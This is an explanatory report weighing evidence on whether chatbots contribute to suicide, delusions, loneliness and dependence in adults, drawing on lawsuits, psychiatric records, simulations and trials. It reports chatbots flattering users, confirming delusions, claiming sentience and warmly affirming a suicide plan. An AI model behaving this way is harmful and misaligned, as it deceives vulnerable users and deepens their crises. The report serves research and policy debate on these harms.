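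Adjustable defaults are probably the best compromise. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study by a Virginia legislative commission, proposes protecting autonomy with defaults that respect privacy and options that suit users' preferences. Emotional features could work similarly. A chatbot would not declare love by default, but an adult could turn this feature on. Lawmakers would then need fixed rules only for behaviour that almost no informed adult would ask for, such as encouraging a suicidal person to hide their plans.

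### The charge of surveillance

Watching for distress means having software analyse what people say in their worst moments. Advocates can reply that a chatbot has to process every message anyway to answer it, so what matters is what else the operator does with the information. Winters and colleagues would ban operators from selling chat logs, using them to choose advertisements, or inferring a user's emotional vulnerabilities beyond what the user's own request required. They would also require a government body to get a wiretap warrant before forcing an operator to hand over chats.

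These limits protect users better against commercial exploitation than against being watched. The bill exempts safety checks from its ban on emotional profiling and lets operators keep chats for up to five years. Its warrant clause covers only disclosure that a government body compels, so it wouldn't stop an operator from choosing to call the police about a user who seemed suicidal. That disclosure may matter most to users who are afraid of being taken to hospital, and they might tell the chatbot less or move to one without safety checks.

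Surveillance is a weak objection to safe defaults. An operator can stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, or have it wind down conversations after two hours, without analysing anyone's mood.

### What would have to be true

Each form of protection depends on different facts. A safe default is worthwhile only if companion features cause serious harm to some adults. People can allege that harm in a lawsuit, but filing one doesn't prove it. Limiting those features would also have to reduce the harm without taking away comfort that people can't find elsewhere or driving them to less careful products. Protection triggered by distress works only if distressed people show it early enough in their messages and the chatbot's response helps them more than it hurts those it flags by mistake. A duty of care requires courts or regulators that can recognise reasonable care, and companies that expect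 to pay when they fall short.

All of these approaches also depend on the assumption that age is a poor guide to who gets hurt. If serious harm were rare after 18, a minors-only rule would prevent most of it without restricting adults.

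## Do chatbots contribute to suicide, self-harm or delusions in adults?

Chatbots have probably strengthened delusions in some adults and may have contributed to some suicides, but nobody knows how often. The evidence comes from lawsuits, psychiatric records, OpenAI's counts of distressed users, chat logs and simulations. Most of the real cases involve people who were already unwell or already blamed a chatbot. These cases can show what went wrong in a conversation, but not what would have happened without it.

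### What users and families allege

The best-known adult cases are among the seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. The one minor, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, died. The Center for Humane Technology describes these allegations about the six adults:

| Adult | Ordinary use | What allegedly followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | School assignments | Affectionate replies to his suicide plans, then death by suicide |
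| Joshua Enneking, 26 | Questions about sports | Death by suicide |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Help with his nature sanctuary | Cosmic theories, a psychiatric breakdown and death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin, 30 | Coding | Belief that he had made a scientific breakthrough |
| Hannah Madden, 32 | Spiritual questions | Messages in the voice of divine beings, and delusions |
| Allan Brooks, 48 | Emails and recipes | Belief that he had found new mathematics, and 300 hours of chat in three weeks |

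The chat logs are the most direct evidence in these cases because they record what the chatbot wrote. On the night Shamblin died, he described his plans to ChatGPT. According to the Center, it sent him many casual, warm replies and only rarely mentioned a crisis line. In its last message, it told him he had done well. Brooks repeatedly asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-play, and it assured him that it wasn't. Irwin also had doubts, and ChatGPT answered them by ranking him above Galileo, Turing and Einstein, according to his lawyer, Meetali Jain, in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Social media on steroids'* (2026). She says hospitals later held him involuntarily more than once.

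Lawyers choose which messages to quote in a complaint, and even a full log can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Ceccanti, whose wife had pleaded with him to give up ChatGPT, had what the Center calls withdrawal symptoms and a psychiatric break when he stopped. He received care but went back to ChatGPT and later died. That sequence could reflect a harmful dependence on the chatbot, or a psychiatric illness that had already begun and would have got worse anyway.

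OpenAI told the Bureau that these were "incredibly heartbreaking situations" and that it had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. In a case about a minor, 16-year-old Adam Raine, the company directly denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

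An adult's case could also involve long-standing suicidal thoughts and a chatbot that recommended a crisis line. Neither rules out that the chatbot contributed to the death, because a chatbot can make someone with such thoughts worse and can undermine its own advice in the next message. But a long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to argue that the chatbot alone explains a death.

Adults and their families have since sued over other chatbots. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, went to Google's chatbot Gemini for comfort during a divorce and to talk about video games, according to his family's lawyer. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports his father's allegation that Gavalas came to believe Gemini was his conscious wife and was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. He went there armed, looking for a humanoid robot and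 a truck that never appeared, and died by suicide a few days later.

Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, but conceded that "AI models are not perfect". It has asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free speech grounds, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). If the father and Google are both right about the facts, Gavalas kept believing that Gemini was conscious after it had told him it was AI. That would be a reason not to rely on disclosure to protect someone who is already deluded.

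O'Brien also reports on a suit over the death of someone other than the user. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her in 2025, are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. An adult's right to take risks with their own life can't justify a risk to a relative who never agreed to it.

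More claims followed in 2026. In July, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, Law360 reports in *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October, Jain's organisation, Tech Justice Law (2026), announced suits by Mariah Hill, who had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Garrett Works. Both say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. By December, a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), though some concern minors.

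Many more people have come forward without suing. Jain told the Bureau that about 250 people had contacted her organisation since May 2024. She said some users spent 10 to 16 hours a day with a chatbot at the height of their delusion or obsession. Another group, the Human Line Project, had documented almost 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by late 2025, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026).

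So many similar accounts make it unlikely that the problem is limited to a few unusual cases. But they can't be used to estimate a rate, because the people who contact these groups already believe a chatbot harmed them, some may appear on both lists, and nobody has counted the adults who had similar conversations and came to no harm.

### What psychiatric records show

The Danish review of psychiatric records avoided part of this problem. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched clinical notes that hospital staff had written during their normal work. Petrova (2026) describes the study in *AI and mental health*. The records contained more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings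 suggested by ChatGPT.

The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. They concluded that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. The main problem was delusions in 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. Smaller groups had problems such as mania or obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Most of the 38 were adults, with a median age of 28.

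Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this doesn't measure the risk of harm to psychiatric patients who use chatbots, because the 54,000 include people who never used one and some whose last contact with the service may have come before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. To calculate that risk, the researchers would have needed to know which patients used chatbots and to follow all of them for a set time.

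The 0.07% figure also doesn't measure how common such harm is among patients, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots. A case was counted only if the patient mentioned a chatbot, the clinician wrote it down and the note contained one of the search terms. Patients who named a product that wasn't among those terms could easily be missing. Østergaard therefore calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's account of the study.

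He is probably right that the search missed many cases, but some of the 38 may not have been cases of harm. The researchers counted a patient if the chatbot had potentially contributed to symptoms, and some of these patients might have become just as ill without it. The 38 are 30% of the 126 patients with a relevant note, but that figure is no better as an estimate of risk, because clinicians are more likely to write down chatbot use that worries them than use that seems harmless.

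In the same records, the researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. These uses may have helped, but the notes can't show that chatbots made these patients better or made the 38 worse.

Østergaard argues that there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, although he and his colleagues say their study doesn't establish a direct causal link. His advice is reasonable for a clinician, who can ask a patient to be careful because a danger is plausible, but it would be a weaker basis for estimating how many people a new law would save.

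Individual case reports give more detail about patients' other circumstances. Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat logs show that the chatbot reassured her she wasn't crazy. But she was also short of sleep and taking a prescription stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. In another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

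*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but can't establish that it does. The reports are still useful because they give details that a keyword search misses. In both cases, a clinician who asked only about the chatbot would have missed another possible cause.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis

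OpenAI can look for signs of crisis across all of ChatGPT's users, including people who never see a psychiatrist. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI didn't convert these percentages into numbers of people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, which would mean about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues give a lower figure of 490,000 for psychosis or mania because they assume about 700 million users. Adding the two groups together would count some people twice, because one user can show both kinds of signs.

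These numbers are uncertain because the conditions OpenAI is trying to detect are rare. The company says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. If its system wrongly flagged only 0.03% of users without symptoms of psychosis or mania, those errors would make up more than 40% of the 0.07% of users flagged for such signs. The system will also miss people who hide their distress or express it indirectly. OpenAI called the estimates initial and warned that they could change materially as its methods and users changed, so they are a poor guide to the number of people in crisis at the end of 2026.

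Even perfect counts would measure how many users are in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. They would include people who were suicidal before they opened the app, people who became suicidal while using it, and people in distress whom it persuaded to call a friend, without distinguishing between them. The figure could even rise if ChatGPT became more helpful and more people in crisis turned to it as a result. The estimates do show that ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis matter a great deal, whatever caused the crisis.

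### How a long conversation could strengthen a delusion

The most common explanation for how chatbots could worsen a delusion is sycophancy, their tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could make even a perfectly rational person confident in a false belief.

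In the model, a user is trying to work out whether a claim is true. Chandra and colleagues give the example of whether vaccines are safe. The correct answer is that they are, but the user starts out 50% confident. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current confidence. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
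2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. An impartial reply passes on one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. She assumes that the reply was impartial.

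With these settings, each reply that supports the false belief multiplies her odds on that belief by 1.5. One such reply takes her from 50% to 60% confidence, and a second takes her to 69%. Once she has received 12 more replies for the false belief than against it, she is over 99% sure that it is true.

An impartial chatbot would usually steer a user away from a false belief, because most of the evidence points to the truth. A sycophantic one repeats her own opinion as if it were new evidence. If half of the replies are sycophantic, once she is more than 60% confident in the false belief, the next reply is more likely to support it than to challenge it. That raises her confidence, which makes her more likely to repeat the belief and get another supportive reply. This can happen even if the chatbot has no goal of deceiving her.

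Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the simulated user almost never became 99% sure of the false belief. She did so significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, rather than to please her, misled her less often than the sycophantic one did, so sycophancy added to the harm from false information alone.

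Two remedies helped in the simulations but didn't solve the problem. A chatbot that was stopped from making things up could still mislead the user by choosing only the true facts that supported her belief, such as a real report of an allergic reaction. Telling her that the chatbot might be sycophantic made false certainty less common but didn't prevent it. Brooks's chat logs suggest that something similar can happen to real people, because he came to suspect his chatbot of flattery but kept spiralling.

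The model leaves out much of what protects people, such as asking a friend or looking things up elsewhere. An isolated person who talks to a chatbot for 12 hours a day is closer to the user in the model than most users are, which may be one reason isolation makes harm more likely.

A deeper limitation is that the user in the model would change her mind if she saw enough conflicting evidence, whereas psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't yield to such evidence. The model therefore explains how someone could arrive at a strange belief better than why they would hold on to it in front of a worried family. Illness, sleep loss or emotional attachment to the chatbot may be needed to sustain the belief.

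### What chat logs and simulated patients add

Chat logs show that constant agreement from the chatbot is common in the conversations of people who became deluded. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use they or their families considered psychologically harmful. The researchers developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, had a language model apply them to every message, and checked a sample of 560 labels by hand. The model's labels matched those of the human reviewers about as well as the reviewers' labels matched one another.

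In the chat logs, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In 21.2%, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, and 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to go on for much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship, and claims of sentience often appeared near such messages. This could be an important addition to Chandra and colleagues' model, in which false certainty takes many rounds to build up, because a user who thinks the chatbot loves them has a reason to keep talking. But people who were already absorbed in a long conversation may also have been more likely to bring up love, and we can't tell from the logs which came first.

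The study includes only people who reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so it can't show how unusual 80% sycophancy is. If chatbots agree with contented users just as often, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded, though it might still be dangerous for people who are vulnerable for other reasons. A comparison with similar users who stayed well would help a lot.

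Researchers can use simulated patients to give different chatbots the same delusional conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced a test of 16 scenarios, each 12 turns long, in which the user's beliefs escalate and sometimes lead to a dangerous request. Another language model scores how far each chatbot confirmed the delusion, helped with the harmful action or offered safety advice. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that many models confirmed delusions in this test, and that every model Samuel Paech, one of the researchers on the chat-log study, tried in a separate test reinforced them.

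These tests are good evidence that chatbots from more than one company give the replies the mechanism requires. They can't show what those replies do to a real person, because a scripted patient doesn't lose sleep, stop seeing friends or become ill. *AI Psychosis* (2026) makes its simulated users more realistic by basing each one on a real person's Reddit posts, because no real conversations between those people and a chatbot were available. Software still generates the users' reactions in that study.

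### Whether the same thing could happen with a suicidal plan

A decision to die may rest on factual beliefs, such as "my family would be better off without me". A sycophantic chatbot could strengthen such a belief in the same way as a belief about vaccines. For example, a user might say that nothing will improve. If the chatbot agrees that the situation sounds unbearable, the user may treat this as an outside opinion and state the belief more firmly the next time. After many such exchanges, the chatbot may treat the user's plan to die as settled and offer comfort instead of questioning it. The quoted messages to Shamblin seem to fit that description.

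Some agreement with users is good care. A counsellor would acknowledge that a suicidal person's pain is real but would not agree that death is the answer. Moore and colleagues found that when users disclosed suicidal thoughts, chatbots frequently acknowledged their feelings and encouraged self-harm in a small number of cases. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts more often, in a third of the cases where users disclosed them.

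The risk may also depend on how long a conversation lasts. The Center for Humane Technology quotes OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows longer. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on testing chatbots for mental health risks, argues that some users drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. They may first use the chatbot compulsively, sleep poorly and withdraw from other people, even when no single reply looks unsafe. Lost sleep could also worsen someone's condition whether or not the chatbot agrees with them.

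There is less evidence for this route to suicide than for delusions. Moore and colleagues' logs contain only 69 confirmed messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, all from people selected because of delusions, and Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't cover suicide. Most of what is publicly known comes from lawsuits.

### Users who say a chatbot stopped them

Some users report the opposite effect. In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (published 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked directly, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide.

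It would be inconsistent to dismiss these reports while accepting the claims of families who say a chatbot caused a death. Both come from people who know the circumstances well but can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Some of the 30 students might have survived without Replika, since many people get through a suicidal crisis. The survey also couldn't reach anyone who had died, and people who disliked the app had probably stopped using it.

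The Replika of 2021 had much weaker language abilities than a chatbot of 2026, so the 3% figure is of little use for judging current systems. It is still a reminder that the same chatbot could help one person through a bad night and make another worse, and that an average effect close to zero would hide both outcomes.

### Telling cause from coincidence

With so many people using chatbots, some will die by suicide soon after a conversation even if the chatbot had no influence. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each week. A conversation shortly before a death is therefore not enough to show that the chatbot caused it, though what the chatbot wrote may be strong evidence in an individual case.

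But a real effect would also be hard to detect. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 5%, it would cause about 70 more deaths a week, and no one could identify those 70 by reading chat logs one at a time. The small number of lawsuits therefore doesn't prove that the harm is small. A similar reduction in suicides would be equally hard to detect.

Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people would not show whether chatbots cause harm. Mania can keep someone awake and talking all night, so heavy use may be an early symptom of the illness rather than its cause. A divorce or bereavement can lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. Researchers could reduce these problems by measuring people's mental health before they start using a chatbot and then following them for months, with dated chat logs to show whether the delusion or the heavy use came first. The case report on substance-induced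 psychosis also recommends long-term studies of whole populations. Such studies would finally give a rate of harm, but researchers could still mistake the effect of an unmeasured cause for an effect of the chatbot.

A randomised experiment would separate the two much better. Petrova reports that Østergaard wants controlled experiments on how different chatbot behaviours affect psychiatric symptoms. No ethics committee should let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot designed to agree with them. But an operator with a less sycophantic version could release it to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, until everyone has it. With users' consent, researchers could compare hospital admissions for psychosis and self-harm between users who have the new version and those still waiting for it.

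That study would have to be enormous. If 1 in 1,000 users would normally go to hospital for one of these reasons during the study, and the new version cut this by a fifth, researchers would need roughly 360,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few universities could recruit that many, but it would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The study would test the effect of sycophancy rather than of chatbots as a whole, which may be more useful to lawmakers deciding what operators should change. Operators control the rollout and the chat logs, so outside researchers would need their cooperation.

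## Does long use leave adults lonelier or more dependent?

Loneliness is much more common than psychosis or suicide, so researchers can study it in trials with hundreds of people. Those trials suggest that a few weeks of chatbot use changes the average adult's loneliness or wellbeing very little, although users can grow more attached to the chatbot. Researchers know much less about longer use. Heavy users tend to be slightly worse off, but that may be partly because unhappy people use chatbots more.

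### Relief after a conversation

The most favourable results come from short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) reports a week-long study in which people felt less lonely after each chat with an AI companion than before it. Loneliness also declined gradually in the control group, so some of the improvement over the week was probably not due to the chatbot.

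The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that using an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. But it describes another study in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion every day. The participants who texted a peer had briefly met that peer in person, which may explain some of the difference.

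Feeling less lonely for an evening is a benefit, but it doesn't show whether someone will be less lonely after six months. A person could feel better after every chat and be as lonely as before by the next morning.

### Trials lasting three or four weeks

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. It found no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships.

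Participants who saw Replika as more human reported a larger social impact, but that impact could be good or bad. The researchers asked how harmful or helpful the chats had been to participants' social lives, then scored each answer by its distance from neutral, so someone who found Replika very helpful would get the same score as someone who found it very harmful. People who wanted company more also tended to see the chatbot as more human, so that desire might explain both the perception and the reported impact.

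The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but would usually miss one of 0.25 or less. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's scores typically vary.)

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each participant was in one of nine groups, each pairing a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

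On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less, with a coefficient of −0.02 for each. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were also small. Compared with open-ended chats, personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4 and lowered emotional dependence by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5.

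The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, 0.10 for dependence and −0.05 for socialising. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so this part of the study was observational. A bad month might have led someone to talk to ChatGPT more.

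Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, later analysed how the preferences of the same 981 people had changed. Daily personal conversations with a chatbot made them more inclined to take personal issues to an AI and less inclined to take them to a human, while conversations on other subjects didn't. In separate experiments, the researchers let people choose a human or an AI to talk to about an emotional experience, then assigned them one or the other at random. A five-minute chat with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. This change in preference is one way that chatbots could gradually displace friends, though it isn't the same as seeing them less.

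*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports the largest of these trials. It is by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the trial, 2,028 British participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to create versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned participants to them.

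After a month, people who had used the warmer versions were no better or worse off than those who had used the colder ones. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 and not statistically significant.

Attachment did change. On a 100-point scale, users of the warmer versions scored about six points higher both for sadness when conversations ended and for wanting AI companionship in future. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

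In the trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This is lower than chance would produce. About 68% came to want it more and about 41% came to like it less, so 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence. The pattern was roughly four percentage points more common with a warmer version than with a colder one, or about one extra case for every 23 people. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one extra case for every 11. The pattern is not a diagnosis of dependence, and the trial ended too early to show whether the wanting would last.

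### Giving up chatbots for two weeks

Researchers can also study people who already use chatbots by asking them to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants.

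Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That change would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after the trial, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

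More than 80% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they were not using it as a companion. The likely explanation is that asking an AI replaces some small exchanges with other people. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have put to an AI. Even a chatbot that doesn't act as a friend could therefore make people slightly lonelier.

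The trial has two important weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have made an effort to be sociable or expected to feel better. The one-day group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The trial also included only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week, and those most attached to a chatbot might have refused.

### A year of using Character.AI

None of these trials lasted long enough to show the effects of a long relationship. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. The survey measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

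People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing and use a year earlier. The standardized coefficient was −0.08, so someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would score roughly a tenth of a point lower on the study's seven-point wellbeing scale than someone with average use, at about the 47th percentile instead of the 50th. The coefficients for companionship (−0.06) and confiding (−0.07) were similar, although the one for confiding was not quite statistically significant. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the coefficient for intensity was somewhat larger, at −0.12.

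Zhang and colleagues write that less time with other people "mainly explained" the association between more intensive use and lower wellbeing, but their figures suggest it explained only about a quarter to a third of it. More intensive use went with less time in person (−0.17), and more time in person went with higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about −0.02, compared with a remaining direct association of −0.06. The direct association was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

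The study also can't show what caused what, because the researchers measured current use, time spent with people in person and wellbeing in the same survey. Falling wellbeing could have led to heavier use, or something else, such as a bereavement, could have caused both. Intensity of use at the start of the year didn't directly predict wellbeing at the end once the researchers took current use into account.

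Another problem is that 62.9% of the original participants didn't complete the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the recruitment website, and nearly all of the roughly 480 people still active there took part. But people who had used chatbots intensively at the start were less likely to return, and so were people with higher wellbeing. If many of the missing participants were heavy users who were doing well, the study would exaggerate the link between heavy use and low wellbeing. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically, but this can't fully account for differences they didn't measure.

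In a 2026 paper in Psychological Science, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn examined whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper among studies that link companion use to problems such as greater loneliness and less offline contact. This kind of study can help show which came first, but Zhao and colleagues cite it as observational research, so the cause remains uncertain, as it does in the Character.AI survey.

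### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies arises because they compared chatbot use with different things. The same person could be less lonely after talking to a chatbot than they were an hour earlier, benefit no more from three weeks of chatbot use than from three weeks of a word game, and still be worse off than if they had chatted with a colleague instead.

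The amount of use also differs. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day on average, mostly because the researchers had asked for five. Many Character.AI users in the year-long study spent half an hour or more a day, and some spent over three hours. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who spend every evening with a companion.

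Some of the results are harder to reconcile. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence after personal conversations, while Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance by almost nine points out of 100. But Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with whatever people wanted to discuss, while Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with political debates, which few people would turn to for comfort. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance also included acting on the chatbot's advice, which someone could do without being distressed by the chatbot's absence.

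The trials make a large average effect over a month unlikely. Zhao and colleagues' result is the best evidence that chatbots displace some human contact, but it concerns ordinary ChatGPT use. The year-long study is more relevant to companionship but provides much weaker evidence about cause. We still don't know whether a small effect in the first month would grow, level off or disappear over several years.

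### What overreliance looks like

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what dependence looks like in conversations, which loneliness averages don't show. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, they used 44 earlier studies to list 14 behaviours that might indicate dependence, then looked for them in 114 chats donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They left out chats that were purely role-play. The table shows how many chats contained each behaviour.

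| Behaviour | What the user does | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a companion | Talks to it as a friend or partner, or credits it with feelings | 58 |
| Sharing private life | Confides personal problems or emotions | 35 |
| Trusting its judgement | Treats its personal advice as credible | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort or closeness | 16 |
| Emotional deference | Lets it judge their feelings or important choices | 13 |
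| Emotional contagion | Changes mood in response to its words | 9 |
| Distress when it breaks role | Gets upset when it acts out of character | 8 |
| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt or rejected by it | 6 |
| Exclusivity | Says it understands or supports them as no person can | 5 |
| Less need for others | Says they have less wish to talk to people | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | Says it fills a gap in human company | 4 |
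| Part of identity | Describes it as part of who they are | 3 |
| Fear of loss | Fears losing it or seeing it change | 2 |
| Compulsive return | Keeps going back after trying to stop | 1 |

At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the chats, but that doesn't mean most of these users were overreliant. The two most common behaviours, treating the AI as a companion and confiding in it, are what people use companion chatbots for. Nguyen and colleagues say no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm, and they suggest looking for recurring combinations, such as deference together with distress and a loss of other support.

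The behaviours that sound most like a serious problem were rare. Some are also hard to find in a transcript, because a user may struggle to stay away from a chatbot without telling it so. Half of the 63 participants whose chats had usable dates had histories covering a few hours or less, which is too short to show how reliance develops.

The researchers looked separately for harm and found signs of it in 12 chats (10.5%). In one, a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking his name. He was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening. Harm often appeared alongside the behaviours in the table, partly because the list of harms included "dependency". People who donate their chats may differ from those who keep them private, so neither percentage is an estimate for companion users in general.

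In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for a much larger population, ChatGPT's weekly active users. It said that about 0.15% of them, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Claypool's figure of about 1.2 million people comes from this estimate. OpenAI looked for patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is a stricter standard than confiding in a chatbot, which helps to explain why the percentage is much lower than Nguyen and colleagues'.

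The estimate has the same problem with false positives as OpenAI's figures for psychosis and suicide. It also can't show how long people stay attached. The same 1.2 million people could show these signs every week, or a much larger number could each show them briefly.

### An average effect and a harm to a few

A trial can find no average effect even if some people are seriously harmed. Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval for emotional health included a fall of 0.05 standard deviations, which would be the average change if one user in 20 got worse by a whole standard deviation and nobody else changed.

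Very rare harms might not appear in a trial. If participants resembled ChatGPT's users, a trial of 981 people would include one or two with the kind of attachment that OpenAI counts, and a trial of 183 would probably include none. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar concentration. Five of the 114 chats they studied contained 60.7% of all the messages with signs of overreliance.

But a small average effect can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product. Suppose chatbots made everyone lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations. Few users would notice the change, but the share above today's cutoff for the loneliest 10% would rise to about 12%. Among 100 million users, that would be nearly two million more very lonely people.

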